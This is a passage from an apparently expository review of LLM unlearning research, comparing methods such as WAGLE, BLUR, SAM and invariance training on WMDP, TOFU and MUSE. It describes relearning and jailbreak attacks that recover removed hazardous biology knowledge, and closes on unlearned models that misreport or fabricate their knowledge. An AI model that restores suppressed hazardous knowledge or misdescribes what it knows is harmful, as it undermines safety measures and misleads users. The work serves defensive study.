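With NPO, WAGLE mostly helps preserve utility. Effectiveness rises by less than 0.02 on both benchmarks, while MMLU rises by 0.128 and TOFU utility by 0.057. LoRA keeps more utility than WAGLE on TOFU and forgets slightly less, but it forgets very little on WMDP. With GradDiff on TOFU, WAGLE instead raises effectiveness from 0.516 to 0.535 and barely changes utility. In the toxicity task, WAGLE lowers the toxicity score on one set of prompts from 0.092 to 0.067, but accuracy on general tasks falls by about one point.

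The paper gives averages over several runs but no error bars, so the smallest differences mean little. The MMLU gain is larger, but it depends on a weak baseline. Plain NPO on the same Zephyr model scored 0.375 here, 0.44 in the SimNPO paper and 0.522 in the group's later study, which unlearned only biology. That spread is wider than WAGLE's gain, so better tuning might have closed much of the gap. The NPO baseline on WMDP also used a retain weight of 4, while all other runs used 1, though this should have helped its MMLU score.

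This paper defines "forget quality" differently from the SimNPO paper. Jia and colleagues compare the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with its truth ratios on the retain set, and report one minus the p-value. A high score means that the model treats the two sets differently. The SimNPO paper compares the unlearned model with a retrained one and reports the p-value itself, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable. TOFU effectiveness averages Jia and colleagues' score with three others, and a model that outputs nonsense can score well on this average. The NPO models with and without WAGLE both produced unreadable characters when asked about a forgotten author. When asked about an author to retain, the WAGLE model wrote a fluent answer, while plain NPO broke down partway through.

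### Putting forgetting first

WAGLE uses its two-level problem only to score weights. The training that follows still minimizes a weighted sum of the forget and retain losses. *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which Liu also co-wrote, applies the two-level idea to the training itself. The lower level minimizes the forget loss, and the upper level picks the model with the lowest retain loss among those that reach that minimum.

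They had measured the two gradients during NPO training on MUSE's news articles and found that they mostly pointed in opposing directions. BLUR therefore removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient:

$$u=\kappa\,\nabla \ell_f+\nabla \ell_r-\frac{\langle\nabla \ell_f,\nabla \ell_r\rangle}{\lVert\nabla \ell_f\rVert^2}\,\nabla \ell_f$$

Here κ is a positive constant, and each step subtracts a small multiple of u from the weights. Suppose a model has two weights, the forget gradient is (1, 0), the retain gradient is (−0.5, 1) and κ is 1. Adding the gradients gives (0.5, 1), which halves the progress on forgetting. BLUR's update is (1, 1), which keeps all of that progress and still improves retention through the second weight.

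On WMDP, BLUR with RMU's losses cut accuracy on the biology questions to 26.9 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for RMU, and the two methods had almost the same MMLU scores (57.0 and 57.1). When a one-billion-parameter model was trained to forget 10 percent of TOFU, BLUR with NPO's loss reached a forget quality of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for NPO and 0.005 for SimNPO, though SimNPO kept slightly more utility.

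Prioritizing forgetting makes sense when a law requires deletion, but a model can minimize the forget loss and still behave differently from one retrained without the data. On MUSE's news articles, BLUR scored 0 for reproducing the forgotten wording, compared with 20.8 for a retrained model, and its privacy leakage was 109.5, no better than NPO's 109.4. Reisizadeh and colleagues say, without giving figures, that prioritizing utility worked less well on the data they tested.

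### Does it help to find the right weights?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing, a popular way to locate facts inside a model, does not reliably predict which layers to edit. They also point out that a successful edit in a suggested place doesn't prove that the place was necessary or better than the alternatives. Hase later co-wrote the group's position paper, and Jia and colleagues cite his finding as a reason for a new kind of score.

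WAGLE avoids part of this objection because it estimates the effect of changing a weight and doesn't try to locate where a fact is stored. Its choice of weights also mattered. With NPO on TOFU, utility was 0.62 when WAGLE chose which weights to freeze and 0.42 when they were chosen at random. But WAGLE still updates at least four-fifths of the model, so its results provide little evidence about whether knowledge has a location. Someone who later fine-tunes the model can also change the weights that WAGLE froze.

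Later studies reach different conclusions about how much the choice of weights matters. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) concluded from controlled experiments that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of weights. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that results depend heavily on how researchers choose the components to edit. They favor editing the layers where the model looks up a fact over the later layers that extract the answer, because an attacker might find another way to extract knowledge that remains in the model.

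This is hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got around this by inserting personal details of invented people into weights they had chosen in advance. They then scored how well each method's changes matched those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. On a one-billion-parameter model, SimNPO made the model forget the details well but scored only 0.515. GradDiff, a simple method, scored 0.915 when restricted to the correct weights. It made the model forget about as well and did less damage to its general abilities. The researchers did not test WAGLE, and deliberately inserted knowledge may be easier to isolate than knowledge from ordinary training.

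Even when a fact is correctly located, that location may be the wrong place to intervene. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, also planted facts in known places. Their localization score identified those places almost perfectly, at 0.981 on the same kind of scale, but the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Updating through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36. The best weights also depended on the loss. When equally large sets were chosen for NPO and SimNPO, only about 14 percent of the weights in either set were in both. This counts against Jia and colleagues' hope for a set of weights that suits every unlearning algorithm. Qian and colleagues' own score keeps the sign that WAGLE discards, adding predicted forgetting and subtracting predicted damage.

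### How much forget data is enough?

Liu's group also studied how much of the forget set unlearning needs. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran RMU and NPO on random samples of the forget set to test for a coreset, a small subset that works as well as the whole. With 5 percent of the WMDP biology texts, RMU was 72.0 percent effective, compared with 69.5 percent for the full set, and the MMLU score fell by less than a point. NPO was 72.5 percent effective, compared with 74.1 percent for the full set. More elaborate ways of choosing the sample did no better than random selection.

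The small samples needed many more passes. RMU normally passes through the WMDP data once, but with 1 percent of the data it needed more than 70 passes. Pal and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity. Unlearning on those words alone reproduced most of the effect.

In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) damaged the forget data instead of shrinking it. They masked random tokens, had the model rewrite the texts, or added watermarks, which are hidden patterns in word choice that identify text as machine-written. They tested the models on the ordinary WMDP biology questions, where lower accuracy means more forgetting.

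| Forget data for RMU | WMDP biology accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Clean | 32.3 | 56.9 |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Rewritten | 31.4 | 56.8 |
| Mild watermark (KGW) | 31.3 | 56.9 |
| Strong watermark (KGW) | 37.6 | 54.6 |

Forgetting weakened once Wang and colleagues masked more than about 30 percent of the tokens. The strongest watermark also made the text barely coherent. With milder damage, more than 93 percent of the questions the models got wrong were the same as after clean unlearning, compared with about 68 percent if the errors were independent. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, NPO removed nearly all verbatim recall in every condition, but rewriting the forget data lowered the score for retained knowledge from 57.2 to 50.7. The researchers attribute the general robustness to the fact that most key terms survive the damage.

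Pal and colleagues think the coreset effect comes from redundancy in the benchmarks, whose forget texts resemble one another, and expect that it would shrink if the examples were independent. That fits WMDP, where the goal is to remove a whole subject and a few articles may be enough to identify it. Results on MUSE suggest that the unlearning methods also contribute. There, too, about 5 percent of the forget set was enough to suppress verbatim recall of the rest. A model retrained on everything except that 5 percent would still have learned the other 95 percent, so the methods must be suppressing far more than the examples they receive. The benchmark counts this as success because its goal is to remove all of the text. The most likely explanation is therefore that the methods suppress text broadly and the benchmarks score this as success.

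Unlearning from a small forget set may also be less durable, which these scores don't measure. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO models on unrelated math problems, the models that had unlearned from a small sample of the biology texts recovered the hazardous knowledge faster than the model that had used the full set.

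## Relearning: how easily removed knowledge comes back

A relearning attack trains an unlearned model a little further to bring the removed knowledge back. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, a paper from Liu's group, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured how little training this takes. They first used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model, which raised its unlearning effectiveness on WMDP to 0.74, about what random guessing would give. Training on 20 examples from the forget set undid nearly half of the unlearning. A single pass over 60 examples undid almost all of it, lowering the score to 0.37, compared with about 0.36 for the original model.

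In a 2024 position paper, the group proposed treating unlearning as a game between a defender and an attacker. Fan and colleagues turned that idea into a training method.

### Training against the worst nearby change

Ordinary unlearning looks for weights θ at which the forget loss is low. Fan and colleagues look for weights at which it stays low after any small change δ:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

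The attacker picks a change δ, with length limited by ρ, to raise the forget loss. The developer then picks θ to keep that loss low even in the worst case. The retain term is the usual one.

Solving the inner problem exactly would mean running an attack at every training step. But over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight line, ℓ_f(θ) + δᵀg, where g is the gradient of the forget loss. It rises fastest along g, so the worst change is a step of length ρ in that direction:

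$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

Each training step moves the weights by δ*, computes the forget gradient there, moves them back, and applies that gradient together with the retain gradient. Researchers first developed this procedure, called sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), to help models perform well on new data.

Putting δ* back into the loss gives roughly ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖g‖, which penalizes steep slopes. The gradient of that penalty contains the Hessian of the forget loss, so the update depends on curvature. For example, if a model has one weight, its forget loss near a minimum is ½cx², where x is the distance from the minimum and c is the curvature. The ordinary loss at the minimum is 0 for any c, but the worst loss within ρ is ½cρ², so SAM favors flat minima. Flat minima are also harder to leave, because if c is 100 times smaller, an attacker must move the weight 10 times as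 far to raise the loss by the same amount.

Fan and colleagues tried four other ways to smooth the forget loss. Randomized smoothing averages this loss over small random changes to the weights. A gradient penalty adds ρ‖g‖ to the loss directly. Curvature regularization penalizes how much the gradient changes over a short step. Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights saved at several points in training.

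### How much survives

The table gives effectiveness on WMDP biology before and after relearning. Each attack made one pass over the examples unless the column says otherwise.

| Method | No attack | 20 examples | 20 examples, 3 passes | 40 examples | 60 examples | MMLU (no attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| NPO + SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
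| NPO + randomized smoothing | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| NPO + gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| NPO + curvature regularization | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| NPO + weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| RMU + SAM | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

SAM does best overall and lowers the MMLU score by two points. Unlearning with NPO raised the unlearning score from 0.36 to 0.74, a gain of 0.38. After an attacker trains on 20 examples, SAM keeps about 90 percent of that gain and plain NPO keeps 55 percent. After 60 examples, SAM keeps about a quarter and plain NPO 3 percent. New examples help the attacker more than repetition does. Three passes over 20 examples involve as much training text as one pass over 60, but leave the SAM model at 0.59 instead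 of 0.45.

The gains are smaller on MUSE. After relearning, the score for reproducing the forgotten news articles word for word rose from 0 to 56.6 with plain NPO and to 51.5 with SAM. The original model scored 58.3.

A small ρ does not guarantee safety against longer training, because the objective covers only weight changes up to length ρ, which Fan and colleagues set to 0.01. Fine-tuning soon moves the weights much further. Adam, the most common optimizer, can move every weight by about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the top of the range they used for unlearning, moving seven billion weights that far produces a total change of length 0.8, or 80 times ρ. Any protection beyond ρ depends on the loss staying flat outside the region that training covered. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered word-for-word recall after relearning from 58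 to 53, but it also lowered the score for retained knowledge from 35 to 24.

RMU loses its effect sooner than NPO, and SAM barely helps it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU editing only three of the model's 32 layers, while an attacker can train all of them. They support this with the finding that SAM worked better with RMU when it covered the first seven layers rather than only those three. But this can't be the full explanation, because GradDiff changes the entire model and relearning on 20 examples still cut its effectiveness from 0.73 to 0.45. With SAM, its effectiveness after relearning was 0.65. The number of layers seems to matter more for how much SAM can help than for how fragile a method is without it.

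SAM also protected against jailbreaks. Adversarial prompts recovered a good deal of knowledge from the plain NPO model but none from the SAM version. Under attack, the plain NPO model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer stayed close to the original model's, while the SAM version's differed from the start.

### Recovery by accident

Companies routinely fine-tune models for new tasks, and this also weakens unlearning, even when nobody is attacking the model. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also from Liu's group, tested six such tasks, including school math problems, news classification and judging the tone of movie reviews. The researchers trained until accuracy on the new task leveled off. RMU's effectiveness on WMDP fell from 0.68 to an average of 0.42, measured at three points during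 the fine-tuning. Math problems can't teach a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Their remedy borrows from invariant risk minimization, a technique for finding a model that suits several training environments at once. Here, each fine-tuning task counts as an environment:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;D)\big|_{w=1}\Big\rVert^2$$

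The term ℓ_u is the usual combination of forget and retain losses, and ℓ is the loss on a fine-tuning dataset D. The number w is a dummy multiplier on the model's output. The penalty is zero when a slight change in w would not alter the fine-tuning loss, and λ sets its strength. This is a weak condition, because a loss that is flat in w can still be steep in the model's billions of weights, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

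When the penalty used only the math problems as D, RMU kept an average effectiveness of 0.65 across the six tasks, five of which had played no part in the unlearning. NPO kept 0.56 with the penalty and 0.47 without it. The models learned the new tasks about as well as before, and adding two more datasets to the penalty brought no further gain. On MUSE's news articles, fine-tuning on a set of commonsense questions raised the NPO model's word-for-word recall from 2.5 to 57.3, compared with 58.4 for the original model. With invariance training, recall stayed at 0.

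Wang and colleagues also compared their method, invariance training, with TAR, which simulates tampering during training. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both methods kept an average score of 0.70, while plain NPO kept 0.61. TAR took about 7,440 minutes to run, compared with 118 for invariance training and 15 for NPO.

Invariance training helped less than SAM against a direct attack with 60 forget examples. After the attack, NPO scored 0.50 and RMU 0.54 with invariance training, compared with 0.54 and 0.60 with SAM. Fan and colleagues reported much worse SAM scores after an attack of the same size, 0.45 for NPO and 0.40 for RMU. The NPO models aren't comparable, because Wang and colleagues' had forgotten far less before the attack. But RMU with SAM started at 0.66 in both papers, and Wang and colleagues don't comment on why it ended at 0.60 in theirs and 0.40 in the other. SAM's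 benefit may depend heavily on how researchers tune the unlearning and the attack.

### Does the optimizer matter?

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a model's weights. Liu's group has published two papers on which kind of optimizer suits unlearning, and their findings appear at first to conflict.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, favored second-order optimizers, which use curvature as well as slope. They started from influence unlearning, an older technique that estimates in one step how the weights would have differed if training had left out the forget set. Its formula has the same form as a step of Newton's method:

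$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,H_t^{-1}g_t$$

Here η is the learning rate, g_t is the gradient and H_t is the Hessian. Influence unlearning takes one such step and relies on rough approximations. SOUL takes many steps using Sophia, an optimizer that estimates only the diagonal of the Hessian and caps the size of each update.

On TOFU, switching GradDiff to SOUL cut accuracy on the forget set from 72.8 to 10.3 percent, while accuracy on the retain set fell from 76.5 to 72.3 percent. SOUL made little difference with NPO, which was already much better at forgetting than GradDiff. Forget accuracy was 16 percent either way, and retain accuracy rose by half a point. Jia and colleagues found that SOUL also held up better against jailbreak prompts, but they say they did not test robustness comprehensively.

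A year later, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, found that optimizers with less information make forgetting more durable. They compared Sophia, ordinary Adam, versions of Adam that store gradients in 8 bits or 1 bit, and zeroth-order optimization, which uses no gradients at all. It nudges the weights in random directions u_i and estimates the slope from the change in loss:

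$$\hat\nabla f(\theta)=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i)-f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

Here q is the number of directions and μ is the size of the nudge. On average, this estimate points along the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is f averaged over small random changes to θ. Zeroth-order optimization therefore smooths the loss much as randomized smoothing does.

On MUSE, NPO models trained with Sophia, Adam and compressed versions of Adam forgot about equally well. When Lang and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, the Sophia model recovered the most forgotten text, and the 1-bit Adam model resisted recovery better than the ordinary Adam model. Against 100 steps of relearning, 1-bit Adam had only an occasional advantage, while zeroth-order optimization was consistently the most resistant. But models trained with zeroth-order optimization forgot less initially and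 lost more of the knowledge they were meant to retain. Lang and colleagues therefore alternated it with Adam, typically switching every 20 steps. On WMDP, this hybrid resisted relearning better than SAM, though zeroth-order optimization alone overtook the hybrid in the longest attacks.

The loss of general ability depends on the unlearning method. After RMU on WMDP, the average score on three general tests was 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with zeroth-order optimization. After NPO, the order reversed, with Adam at 33.1, the hybrid at 35.9 and zeroth-order optimization at 41.1.

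*SOUL* mostly measures how well a model forgets before anyone tampers with it, while *Downgrade to Upgrade* mostly measures what remains afterward. Lang and colleagues' main experiments tested Sophia only against rounding, so they don't establish that second-order unlearning is easier to reverse by relearning. In their comparison with Adam, the zeroth-order and hybrid runs used learning rates up to five times Adam's. This may account for some of the durability, since Lang and colleagues cite evidence that a higher learning rate makes unlearning more robust to rounding.

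### Suppressed or removed?

A model retrained on the facts that a developer tried to remove might be learning them again rather than recovering them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning on some of the facts and testing on others. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned model reached more than 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Unlearning more aggressively did not prevent the recovery, even though it badly damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep. They concluded that the methods had hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

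The ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone gets some answers right. If the original model gets 64 percent of four-option questions right, a ratio of 88 percent means 56 percent right, which is about four-fifths of the original model's lead over guessing. Fan and colleagues' SAM model scored almost the same, 55 percent, after 60 examples.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that even a model that appears ruined may have lost very little. They used gradient ascent to process 100 successive removal requests on the six-billion-parameter Yi model. Accuracy fell from 78.9 to 9.1 percent on the forget set and from 65.5 to 6.2 percent on the retain set. Brief training on the forget set restored the accuracies to 80.0 and 65.0 percent. That training did not include the retain set, so the model can hardly have relearned it from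 scratch. The model's internal activations also returned close to their original pattern. With a learning rate six times as high, the loss was permanent on both sets, with accuracy still around 2 percent after relearning.

The ideal is permanent forgetting that leaves other knowledge intact, and Xu and colleagues came closest to it by combining the group's WAGLE with GradDiff. In one run, forget accuracy fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent after unlearning and recovered only to 31.5 percent after relearning, while retain accuracy fell from 65.5 to 51.4 percent and recovered to 53.5 percent. They class this result as non-catastrophic, but a 12-point loss in retain accuracy is a lot of damage. They were also right to call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible", because they attacked this model only with unrelated data and a similar one only with retained data, whereas their other experiments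 showed that forget data restores knowledge fastest.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, distinguish three depths of unlearning: suppressing a behavior, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which they define as matching a retrained model. None of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting, but that standard is demanding, and missing it doesn't prove that all the knowledge remains. The quarter of the gain that SAM keeps after 60 examples could be removal or stronger suppression, and accuracy scores can't distinguish the two. For RMU and NPO without defenses like SAM, though, recovery through unrelated fine-tuning is strong evidence of suppression.

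### What a higher cost of recovery is worth

Suppression can still be useful if it makes the knowledge hard enough to recover, and how hard that must be depends on the threat. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient for copyrighted text, where the usual worry is that someone will prompt the model into reproducing a passage. They think personal data requires weakening the model's internal representations of it, and hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting.

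Invariance training works well against accidental relearning, since a customer who fine-tunes a model on math problems isn't looking for hazardous biology and won't keep trying. SAM's protection against a deliberate attacker is weaker. Plain NPO drops to 0.57 after 20 examples, and SAM is below that by 40, so the attacker needs less than twice as many. Even a modest delay is useful to a company that hosts its model, because it can limit or inspect what customers fine-tune it on. Once the weights are public, however, one person who restores the knowledge can share the result with everyone else.

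Later work has built on SAM without settling this. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, apply it to both the forget and retain losses and add a stopping rule. The developer sets a threshold α for how badly the model should predict the forget set, and training minimizes the retain loss subject to that requirement. A multiplier λ controls the pressure to forget:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\mu\,(\alpha-L_f)\big)$$

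Here L_f is the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, and μ sets how fast λ changes. Suppose λ is 1, μ is 0.5 and α is 4. If L_f is 3, the model hasn't forgotten enough, and λ rises to 1.5. If L_f is 7, λ falls to 0 and the forget updates stop, whereas gradient ascent has no stopping point. Choi and colleagues report a better balance of forgetting and utility on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, but caution that stability under small weight changes does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

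### Honesty after unlearning

Unlearning can also change how truthfully a model describes its own knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) tests this on WMDP by measuring self-knowledge (whether a model can identify what knowledge it has) and self-expression (whether its answers reflect that knowledge). Every existing method tested failed on at least one. The paper proposes ReVa, a method that scores better on honesty but still does poorly on multiple-choice questions. The experiments don't test whether this improvement in honesty survives relearning.

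Unlearning is usually judged by comparison with a retrained model, and this standard can conflict with honesty. When asked for an author's name, the retrained TOFU model made one up, so an unlearned model that does the same counts as a success. An honest model would say that it doesn't know. In one of *SOUL*'s examples, the GradDiff version answered a question about a forgotten author's book with a row of opening parentheses, which is useless to the reader and clearly shows that something is wrong with the model. A version trained to decline such questions did better, replying that the subject was outside its expertise. But a membership test, which checks whether a text was in the training data, still identified the forgotten material about as easily as before unlearning.
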